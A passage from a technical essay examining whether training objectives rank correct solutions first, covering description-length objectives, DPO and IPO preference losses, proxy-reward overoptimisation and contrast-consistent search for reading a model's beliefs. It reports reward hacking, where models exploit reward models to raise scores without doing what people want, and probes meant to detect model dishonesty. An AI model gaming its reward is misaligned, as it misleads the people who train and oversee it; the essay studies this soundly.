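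With roughly 16,000 training strings, the errors on long strings would on average add more than the 8 bits to the description length. But the objective would then rank other leaky counters above the exact one. A bias of 15 takes 13 bits to encode and fails only at around n = 1,400, and no realistic sample would contain a string with n that large. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gate rounds to exactly 1 only for biases of 18 or more, which take at least 15 bits. So in this architecture and code, an exact counter always takes slightly more bits to encode than one that is good enough for the data.

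This fault is much milder than those of the L1 and L2 objectives in the grid search, under which a network that ignores its input scored better than the exact one. A counter that works up to 1,400 may be enough in practice, but the objective still doesn't identify the exact solution.

### Why the slice missed it

Lan and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion from two-dimensional slices of the loss. The table shows the lowest description length score in the slice around each LSTM and the test accuracy at that point.

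| Centre of the slice | Lowest score | Test accuracy there |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built | 3,920 | 100% |
| Best trained, with early stopping | 5,880 | 78.0% |
| Best trained, without early stopping or a penalty | 5,870 | 69.7% |

The hand-built network had the lowest, and so best, score of the networks they explored around it. They take this as a sign that searching with this objective would lead to the correct solution, at least in this neighbourhood. They caution that the exploration wasn't exhaustive and that a worse network with a better score could exist.

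But random slices are a poor test of this objective. A step in a random direction changes weights to values that take more bits to describe. It might turn 127 into 129.371, which lengthens that weight's description from 19 bits to 57. Over all the weights that move, this adds hundreds of bits. Almost any network with simple weights would therefore look like a minimum, because nearly every neighbour has a much longer description than the centre, whether or not it counts correctly.

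The hand-built network isn't a minimum if we allow changes from one simple fraction to another. Replacing every 127 with 31 and every 254 with 62 shortens the description by 64 bits and barely changes the predictions. A random slice would never contain the modified network or the leaky one.

A control experiment could check this explanation:

1. Take the leaky counter with a bias of 7, which is wrong but has simple weights.
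2. Draw slices around it with the same procedure and several random seeds.
3. See whether the lowest point is again at the centre.

If it is, the original result came from the simple weights and provides little evidence about correctness. A better test would then change one weight at a time to another short fraction. Trying 20 values for each of the 108 parameters takes 2,160 evaluations, fewer than the 2,601 in one slice.

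The trained networks' cross-entropy is almost the same as the hand-built network's, so nearly all of the gap of 1,960 comes from the length of the model's encoding, about 18 bits per parameter. Lan and colleagues rounded the trained weights only to fractions with denominators up to 1,000, so the encoding includes digits that may not matter. For example, rounding 1,527/1,000 to 3/2 shortens its encoding from 45 bits to 11. A fair comparison would first round the trained weights as coarsely as possible without noticeably worsening the networks' predictions.

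Abudy and colleagues' gradient descent runs show how large this effect can be. One run started from a correct aⁿbⁿ network whose weights took 274 bits to write down. Training without a penalty changed the network only slightly and improved the fit by less than 3 bits, but the weights then took 5,524 bits, about 20 times as many.

### A version for gradient descent

The description length changes in jumps as one fraction replaces another, so gradient descent can't minimise it. Abudy and colleagues ran their genetic searches on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, even though the networks take only a few hundred bits to describe. Their gradient descent runs took less than an hour on a personal computer.

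Shaw and colleagues built a description length objective for transformers that gradient descent can use. Each weight has a range of likely values, described by an average and a spread, in place of a single number. The objective is

KL(β ‖ α) + E[−log₂ p(Y | X, w)]

Here β is the distribution over weights that training adjusts, and α is a prior shared by the sender and receiver of the description. The second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the labels Y, given the inputs X and weights w drawn from β. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β is from α and corresponds to |H|. If β equals the prior for some weight, that weight adds no bits. If the prior puts half of its probability on −1 and half on +1, a weight that must be +1 takes one bit to describe.

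This removes the need to choose a precision in advance, since weights that tolerate noise take few bits to encode. The prior is a mixture of bell curves that groups of weights share. Training also adjusts the prior, so weights take fewer bits when they cluster around a few values. The fraction code doesn't get shorter when weights cluster, so it uses the full 19 bits for each of the thirteen weights of 127 or −127 in the hand-built LSTM.

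Shaw and colleagues chose this form because they could prove a bound on its minimum. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. They show that, as the transformer's size limits grow, the minimum of their objective is at most a constant above the smallest possible sum of a function's Kolmogorov complexity and the number of bits needed to encode the data using that function. They prove this by compiling an interpreter into the transformer's weights and storing the program in extra input tokens, at one bit per bit of program. The constant doesn't depend on the data, but it could easily exceed the few hundred bits that separate networks in small tasks like these.

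### The parity test

In Shaw and colleagues' parity experiment, only the compiled network could handle strings longer than the 20 bits seen in training. It has 42 layers, and its program reads one position per layer and flips its answer at each 1. The table adds the bits for the model to the bits for the 100,000 training labels.

| Starting weights | Objective | Model bits | Data bits | Accuracy on longer strings |
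|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | – | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Description length | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The optimiser ended far from the objective's minimum, since the compiled solution scores about 3,200 times better than the trained network. The trained network also scored worse than a useless one. With all the weights near zero and a prior concentrated there too, the model would take almost no bits to describe, and guessing would encode the labels at one bit each, for a total of about 100,000 bits. The trained network's total was 28 times as high.

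Replacing Adam with plain stochastic gradient descent didn't help. The description length of the model fell slightly to 2.4 million bits, but that of the data given the model rose to 158,000 bits, which is worse than guessing.

The objective correctly ranks the compiled network ahead of the trained ones, so the immediate problem is the optimiser. The objective may still not identify the intended solution, because an even shorter network might fit strings of up to 20 bits and fail on longer ones, as the leaky counter does.

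To find out why training failed, Shaw and colleagues turned to a much smaller task, copying four binary inputs through a network with 16 hidden units. A hand-written solution had a total description length of 98.7 bits. They tried giving the model's description length five different levels of emphasis in training, but the best trained network still needed 337 bits. The prior in the hand-written solution had several narrow peaks, but in training it collapsed into one broad hump. Training may get stuck there because random starting weights are spread out, so a broad prior fits them best, and a broad prior does little to push the weights into clusters. Shaw and colleagues suggest looking for training procedures that discourage this collapse, or for other objectives with the same guarantee.

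### Could L1 or L2 work after all?

One recent result narrows the case against ordinary penalties. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights must be multiples of a fixed step δ. For such networks, the smallest weights that can compute a function f satisfy

min Σ|w|ᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity and p is 1 for L1 or 2 for L2. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows.

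This is because the fixed step makes every non-zero weight at least δ in size, so a network with a small penalty can have only a few of them. Each weight's position in the network can carry information, but its decimals can't encode a long list of bits. In Abudy and colleagues' searches, weights could be fractions of any precision, so a network with smaller weights could have a description three times as long.

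This suggests trying L1 or L2 with weights restricted to a coarse grid. But the theorem is about the limit of very complex functions, so it gives little information about a 139-bit counter. It also assumes a well-chosen λ and perfect minimisation. Musat doesn't analyse training, so the result gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find these solutions.

### Measuring description length from the training run

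Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, avoid encoding the weights because any code for them requires a choice of precision, which affects the result. They use a prequential code instead, in which the sender transmits the labels in blocks and encodes each block with a network trained on the previous ones. The receiver repeats the same training, so the sender doesn't need to transmit the weights.

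Suppose encoding four blocks takes 100, 60, 30 and 20 bits, or 210 in total, and the final network could encode all four in 15. The difference of 195 bits is called the regret. Yang and colleagues prove that when the final network fits its training data almost perfectly, the average regret is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, given the inputs. On two standard image datasets, the average regret had a correlation above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

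This measure can't replace |H| in the comparisons above. A hand-built network has no training run, so it has no regret of its own. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) states that the prequential length depends on the learning algorithm and includes no penalty for the model's complexity. The proof also doesn't cover aⁿbⁿ, where the random choices during the a's prevent a near-perfect fit.

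Prequential length could still be useful for comparing training recipes. The sender and receiver share the training procedure, including early stopping, so one could calculate the prequential length of the same recipe with and without early stopping. The difference would measure, in bits, how much early stopping helps on a given dataset, without requiring a known good solution.

### What an objective is worth if nobody can minimise it

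When an objective misranks solutions, a stronger optimiser can make the result worse, as exact search did for translation. Description length ranks solutions better on parity, where a solution with a far better score also works on longer strings, so a stronger optimiser could improve the result by finding it.

The objective can also score networks that were not produced by gradient descent. For example, if a language model wrote several networks that fit the same data, the objective could help choose among them. These networks often have simple weights, so their description length would depend more on their structure than on arbitrary digits in the weights.

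Description length is harder to use for choosing among ordinary trained networks. Of Lan and colleagues' two trained LSTMs, the one trained without early stopping had a slightly better description length score (5,870 against 5,880) but lower accuracy. Someone choosing between them by raw score instead of with a validation set would have picked the less accurate one.

Even perfect minimisation would give only a limited guarantee. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most 2ᵏ predictors can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. With so few candidates, a bad one is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck, so k/ε examples are enough, up to constant factors, to bring the error rate down to ε. If we treat the 870 bits for parity as an ordinary description length, 100,000 noiseless examples would limit the error to about 0.6% with 95% confidence.

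That limit applies only to new strings from the training distribution, here strings of up to 20 bits. For longer strings, it helps only if the shortest rule that fits the short strings is also the rule the designers intended. That may well be true for parity, but the leaky LSTM shows that a small saving in bits can favour a rule that fails just beyond the training range.

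## Preference, reward and honesty training, where no known good solution exists

The comparisons so far needed a correct network to score, explore or train from. Nobody can write down the weights of a language model that is reliably helpful and honest, or specify that behaviour fully enough for a compiler or another language model to produce them. This leaves no known good solution to use in Ng's comparison.

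It is much easier to describe a bad solution, such as a model that answers every prompt with gibberish. This suggests a substitute test:

1. Describe a solution that everyone would reject.
2. Calculate its score on the training objective.
3. Compare that score with an acceptable model's score, or with the best score that any model could get.

If a bad solution scores better than an acceptable one, the objective ranks them in the wrong order. This happened when the all-zero network beat the exact aⁿbⁿ network under a strong L1 penalty. If a bad solution reaches the best possible score, an acceptable solution can at best tie with it.

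Many objectives depend only on a model's outputs, so we can often do the calculation without any weights. We still have to ask whether a real network could produce those outputs and whether training would lead it to do so. The test can show that the objective is at fault, but never that the optimiser is, because even if one bad solution scores poorly, another may score well.

### Direct preference optimisation

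Developers often show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is

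m = log[π(w)/π(l)] − log[π_ref(w)/π_ref(l)]

DPO loss = −log σ(τ · m)

Here π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives it. The margin m measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. The constant τ is supposed to set how strongly the loss pulls the model back towards its starting point.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that this pull fails when everyone prefers the same answer. We can see this from the formula:

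1. For any positive τ, σ(τ · m) rises with m and approaches 1 without reaching it.
2. The loss therefore falls whenever m rises, and approaches 0 without reaching it.
3. As π(l) goes to zero, m grows without limit.

The loss keeps falling as the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, and τ affects only how fast it falls. The starting model's probabilities are constants in the formula, so they can't prevent this.

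That may be acceptable if people are unanimous. But suppose 80% of people prefer w. With unlimited labels, the loss is lowest when τ · m = log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. If τ is 1 and the starting model finds both answers equally likely, the trained model gives w with a probability of 0.8, which is sensible. But with only three labels, all three favour w about half the time, and with a single label the data are always one-sided, so part of the problem is finite data.

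Azar and colleagues propose a different loss, identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the margin a finite target:

IPO loss = (m − 1/(2τ))²

The table compares the losses for one pair with τ = 1 and a starting model that gives both answers a probability of 0.5.

| Probability of the preferred answer | Margin m | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.622 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0 |
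| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.105 | 2.88 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.010 | 16.8 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.001 | 41.0 |

The IPO loss has a minimum at a probability of 0.622 when τ = 1, while the DPO loss has no minimum. In IPO, the constant τ controls how far training moves the model from its starting point, as intended. The target probability is 0.512 with τ = 10, close to the starting model, and 0.993 with τ = 0.1.

Azar and colleagues call DPO's behaviour overfitting and say that early stopping can help curtail it, but they prefer to change the objective. They also suggest why RLHF may suffer less from it. With unanimous labels, the optimal reward model would put an infinite gap between the two answers' rewards, but in practice training leaves the gap finite. This underfitting keeps the language model closer to its starting point. Incomplete minimisation helps here, as Abudy and colleagues suspect it does in gradient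 descent generally.

### A gibberish model with a good score

A real model can give far more than two answers. Suppose there is a third answer, gibberish, that never appears in the preference data, and the starting model gives each of the three answers a probability of 1/3. The table shows scores for four possible models, again with τ = 1.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Gibberish | DPO loss | IPO loss |
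|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.105 | 2.88 |
| B | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.99899 | 0.010 | 16.9 |
| C | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0 | 0.474 | 0 |
| D | 0.00622 | 0.00378 | 0.99 | 0.474 | 0 |

Model B almost always produces gibberish and has the lowest DPO loss of the four. IPO avoids this misranking, but it can't distinguish C from D, which produces gibberish 99% of the time. Both losses depend only on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so a model can give both answers almost no probability without penalty.

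Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single best solution, but only if the data cover every answer the model could give. In an appendix, they describe a three-answer case like this one with infinitely many best solutions. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) give a similar example for DPO and point out that preference data cover only a tiny part of what a language model could write. They also trained a small recurrent network on a single preference pair. Training with DPO, IPO or a third loss, SLiC, moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

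*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) tracked answer probabilities during training in a toy model with four prompts and ten possible answers, two of which never appeared in the preference data. At first, the preferred answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later, the preferred answers also became less likely, and the probability moved to the two unseen answers. Stopping when the preferred answers were most likely would have given a better model.

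Their explanation is that the loss is steeper with respect to the rejected answer's probability, π(l), than the preferred answer's, π(w). The ratio of the slopes is π(w)/π(l), which is 50 when π(w) is 0.5 and π(l) is 0.01. On this account, training mostly pushes the rejected answer down, and the preferred answer falls with it because the two often share words and patterns. This is plausible but not a proof, because the slopes are equally steep with respect to log-probabilities, so the outcome depends on how the network's weights link the answers.

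### Preference training within a single epoch

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether this matters for real language models. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of the pull towards the starting model. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset. When the pull was weak, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of an epoch and then got worse.

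This is stronger evidence against the objective than the aⁿbⁿ experiment provides. Quality fell during the first epoch, when every pair is new and the model can't be memorising examples through repetition. An excessive learning rate could also have contributed, and GPT-4's verdicts are a proxy for human judgment. But among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between loss and summary quality, which is hard to reconcile with a sound objective.

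IPO was less prone to the decline than DPO and SLiC, and the largest IPO model showed little or none. But *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports the decline with both DPO and IPO in a 7-billion-parameter model. Runs with very large gaps between the likelihoods of better and worse answers lost quality after about 1,000 steps, or half an epoch. Shi and colleagues checked their models every 50 steps so that they could stop training early.

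Later work has found both strengths and weaknesses in IPO. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, found that its squared loss beat DPO's logistic loss on a summarisation task. They attribute this to curvature, since the logistic loss is nearly flat at large margins and so barely constrains the model there.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that IPO can rank answers wrongly even when the data cover all of them and the preference probabilities are known exactly. Suppose 51% of people prefer answer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 99% prefer B to C. A wins both its comparisons. But if the training pairs draw on all three answers equally, IPO ranks each answer by its average share of the votes, counting 50% for a comparison with itself. A gets 50.7% and B gets 66%, so B comes first. People can reasonably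 disagree about whether B is the wrong winner, since its victory over C is so large. However, Chen and colleagues show that for any fixed way of choosing the pairs, some set of preferences makes IPO fail to put the majority's favourite first.

### Repairs to preference training

Developers still limit how long they train on preferences. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the language model of that name, says that performance on different kinds of task peaked after different amounts of preference training, and that further training hurt. The developers tried several learning rates and dataset sizes to control the total amount of optimisation, then chose the best setting with a separate development set. They cite Azar and colleagues on the importance of early stopping. A smaller dataset limits training as a stopping rule does, so a recipe can rely on limited optimisation without a step called early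 stopping.

Another repair is to add a term, −log π(w), that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely. In the gibberish example, this raises model A's DPO loss from 0.105 to 0.21 and model B's from 0.010 to 6.92, so model A now has the lower loss, as it should.

*GroupDPO* (2026) reports how much such a term can matter. The table shows mathematics benchmark scores for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained with a DPO variant on groups of eight answers.

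| Benchmark | Without the term, step 200 | Without the term, step 1,139 | With the term, step 500 | With the term, step 1,139 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.2 | 0.0 | 87.4 | 85.8 |
| AIME24 | 16.0 | 0.0 | 29.8 | 23.5 |
| Olympiad | 43.0 | 0.0 | 54.7 | 52.0 |

Without the term, training to the end produced a model that scored zero. With it, the choice of checkpoint mattered far less, although the final scores were still lower on all three benchmarks. Much of the apparent need for early stopping came from leaving the term out of the objective. But the term needs careful weighting. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, models that gave preferred answers a very high likelihood recalled facts better but produced less varied output, and the best models did not have the highest likelihoods.

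Researchers have not settled on one cause or cure. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the joint fall in the likelihood of preferred and rejected answers as common and concerning, and attributes it to the lack of normalisation in the reward that losses like DPO implicitly define. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several models on separate parts of the data and combines them pessimistically, so that an answer does well only if it scores consistently well across the models. Gibberish that happens to score well on one model would then be unlikely to do well overall.

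### Reinforcement learning on a proxy reward

In RLHF, the reward model is a proxy for what people want. Measuring how far training on a proxy can depart from that goal requires knowing the true quality of every answer, and asking people is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define true quality. They trained smaller proxy models on its comparisons of pairs of answers.

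They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, with no further training of the language model. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the new and original models, the gold score followed these curves:

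best-of-n: d(α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. As an example, suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n:

| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Once best-of-n sampling draws more than about 147 answers per prompt, drawing more makes the selected answer worse. Best-of-n involves no gradient descent, so learning rates and local minima can't explain the decline. The problem is the score used to select the answer, as it is with exact search in translation.

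RLHF usually includes a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty only made the model settle at a shorter distance, which they describe as "akin to early stopping". They caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, a recipe with a strong KL penalty and no stopping rule relies on limited optimisation as much as one that stops early, even though the penalty is part of the written objective.

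### Why more prompts don't help

In the coin example, more tosses shrank the advantage of the false answer, but more prompts don't correct a fixed proxy reward. Suppose that padded answers have a true quality of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1.3, while concise answers score 1.0 on both. The proxy scores padded answers 0.3 higher whether there are ten prompts or ten million, because more prompts only give a more accurate average of the wrong score.

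More human comparisons can help because they change the proxy itself. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, with more comparisons, gold scores were higher and declined less. Finite data therefore still matters when developers train the reward model. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of the same problem, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. More labels of the same kind wouldn't close the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want, which Gao and colleagues note their experiment leaves out.

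Reliance on early stopping is better evidence of a faulty objective here than it was for aⁿbⁿ, where a sound loss would almost certainly have needed early stopping too. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers at every step and has no fixed set of correct outputs to memorise, so a sound reward should need early stopping less often. A small set of prompts or an unstable optimiser could still make it necessary.

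Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, removed sampling error by using small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent walks across. They knew the rules of these environments exactly, so they could calculate each agent's expected reward instead of estimating it. They drew pairs of true and proxy rewards at random and optimised the proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Finite data can't explain any of these declines. The percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it doesn't show how often real proxies fail.

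### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop training. They describe an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving later steps less weight. These weighted frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in the same space. The further the point lies in that direction, the higher the agent's expected reward.

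Suppose that we know the true reward's direction is at most an angle θ from the proxy's direction. Training moves the behaviour in some direction at an angle φ from the proxy. In the worst case, the true reward lies on the far side of the proxy, at an angle of φ + θ from the direction of movement. If that sum exceeds 90 degrees, the step could lower the true reward. This gives the rule

stop when cos φ < sin θ

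The agent can measure cos φ without knowing the true reward, because cos φ is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, divided by the largest possible gain. With θ = 30 degrees, training should stop when this ratio falls below 0.5. With θ = 10 degrees, it can continue until the ratio falls below 0.17.

The ratio tends to fall during training because the possible behaviours have limits. At first, the behaviour can move straight in the proxy's direction. Once it reaches a limit, such as an action's frequency falling to zero, it must move along the boundary, where each unit of distance adds less proxy reward and may reduce true reward.

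The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops training as soon as any possible true reward could fall, even if most would still rise. It also needs a correct bound on θ, which is hard to get for a language model, and if the bound is too small, the guarantee no longer holds.

The stopping rule by Mahsereci and colleagues guards against sampling noise in a similar way. Here too there is a version without stopping, a penalised objective given by Karwowski and colleagues. Optimising it fully yields the best worst-case true reward of all possible behaviours, whereas a stopping rule can only choose among the behaviours that training passes through.

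### Is stopping a reasonable response?

Someone who trains on a proxy can accept that the objective is faulty and still defend early stopping. The proxy score isn't what people want, but nobody has a perfect reward to use instead. If moderate optimisation improves the model and further optimisation harms it, stopping in between is sensible. Karwowski and colleagues show that early stopping can even come with a guarantee.

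I find this reply convincing as a defence of early stopping, but it doesn't show that the proxy is a good objective. If the proxy is at fault, a stronger optimiser won't help much, and it is better to improve the reward. One way is to update the reward model with new human feedback collected during training. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, each with a new reward model, raises the final gold score by β · d · log k.

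The Chinese developer DeepSeek used both approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a reasoning model, says the company avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them in large-scale training. It used rules instead, such as checking a final answer or running code against test cases. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, this way for 10,400 steps, and its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

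Rules can't measure general helpfulness, so the final model, R1, also needed learned preference rewards. DeepSeek used these only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that more steps "may lead to reward hacking", meaning that the model raises its score without doing what people want. The same basic algorithm ran about 26 times as long on the rule-based reward as on the preference reward. This wasn't a controlled experiment, since the starting models and some settings differed, but the difference in length is what we would expect if the need to stop early came mainly from the reward.

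The rule-based reward also had faults. R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, because the rules checked only the answer and the format. For R1, DeepSeek repaired the objective instead of stopping training sooner. It added a reward for using the target language consistently, which slightly lowered performance but made the model's reasoning more readable.

### Contrast-consistent search

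A language model may produce statements that conflict with information stored in its weights. If researchers could read out what the model "believes", they could detect such dishonesty. But they have no labels for a model's beliefs, especially on questions that people can't answer.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed a method without labels called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the language model's internal activations for both. A small classifier, called a probe, then gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises

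[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would give a loss of 0.25. The method assumes that few features other than truth would be this consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can be. Let h be such a feature, for example whether the question contains an even number of words, with a value of 1 for yes and 0 for no. Take the probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h:

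- The first term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0.
- In the second term, one of h and 1 − h is always 0, so the term is 0 as well.

The word-counting probe has a loss of exactly 0, the lowest possible value. A perfect truth probe also has a loss of 0, as does a probe that is wrong about every question. This is the simplest form of the test with a known bad solution, and the bad solution ties with the good one. Adding questions doesn't break the tie, because the proof works for any number of them.

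Farquhar and colleagues also prove this for probes that aren't perfectly confident. You can make any probe give any other set of yes and no answers by replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ on each question where the probe's answer differs from the one in that set. The new probe has the same loss, provided that the second term treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike.

These proofs don't show that training finds such probes, or that a probe with a simple form could express every feature. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews, which CCS normally learns to classify as positive or negative. With the language model Chinchilla, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Many of the probes had instead learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

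In a more realistic version, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative, and the probes mostly predicted her opinion. Another version asked about the topics of short texts and described only Alice's general views, but almost half of the probes still learned her opinion on texts about companies.

The probes in each experiment differed only in their random starting weights, yet some learned one feature and others learned another, as we would expect from a tie. The tie also means that we can learn little about the loss from the method's original successes. Farquhar and colleagues found that principal component analysis, a standard technique for finding the direction in which the data vary most, gave similar predictions without using the CCS loss.

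Early stopping can't fix an objective like this. A probe that has learned the truth and one that has learned Alice's opinion can both minimize the loss, so a falling loss doesn't show which one training is approaching. Choosing between them requires information that isn't in the loss, such as labels for some of the questions.
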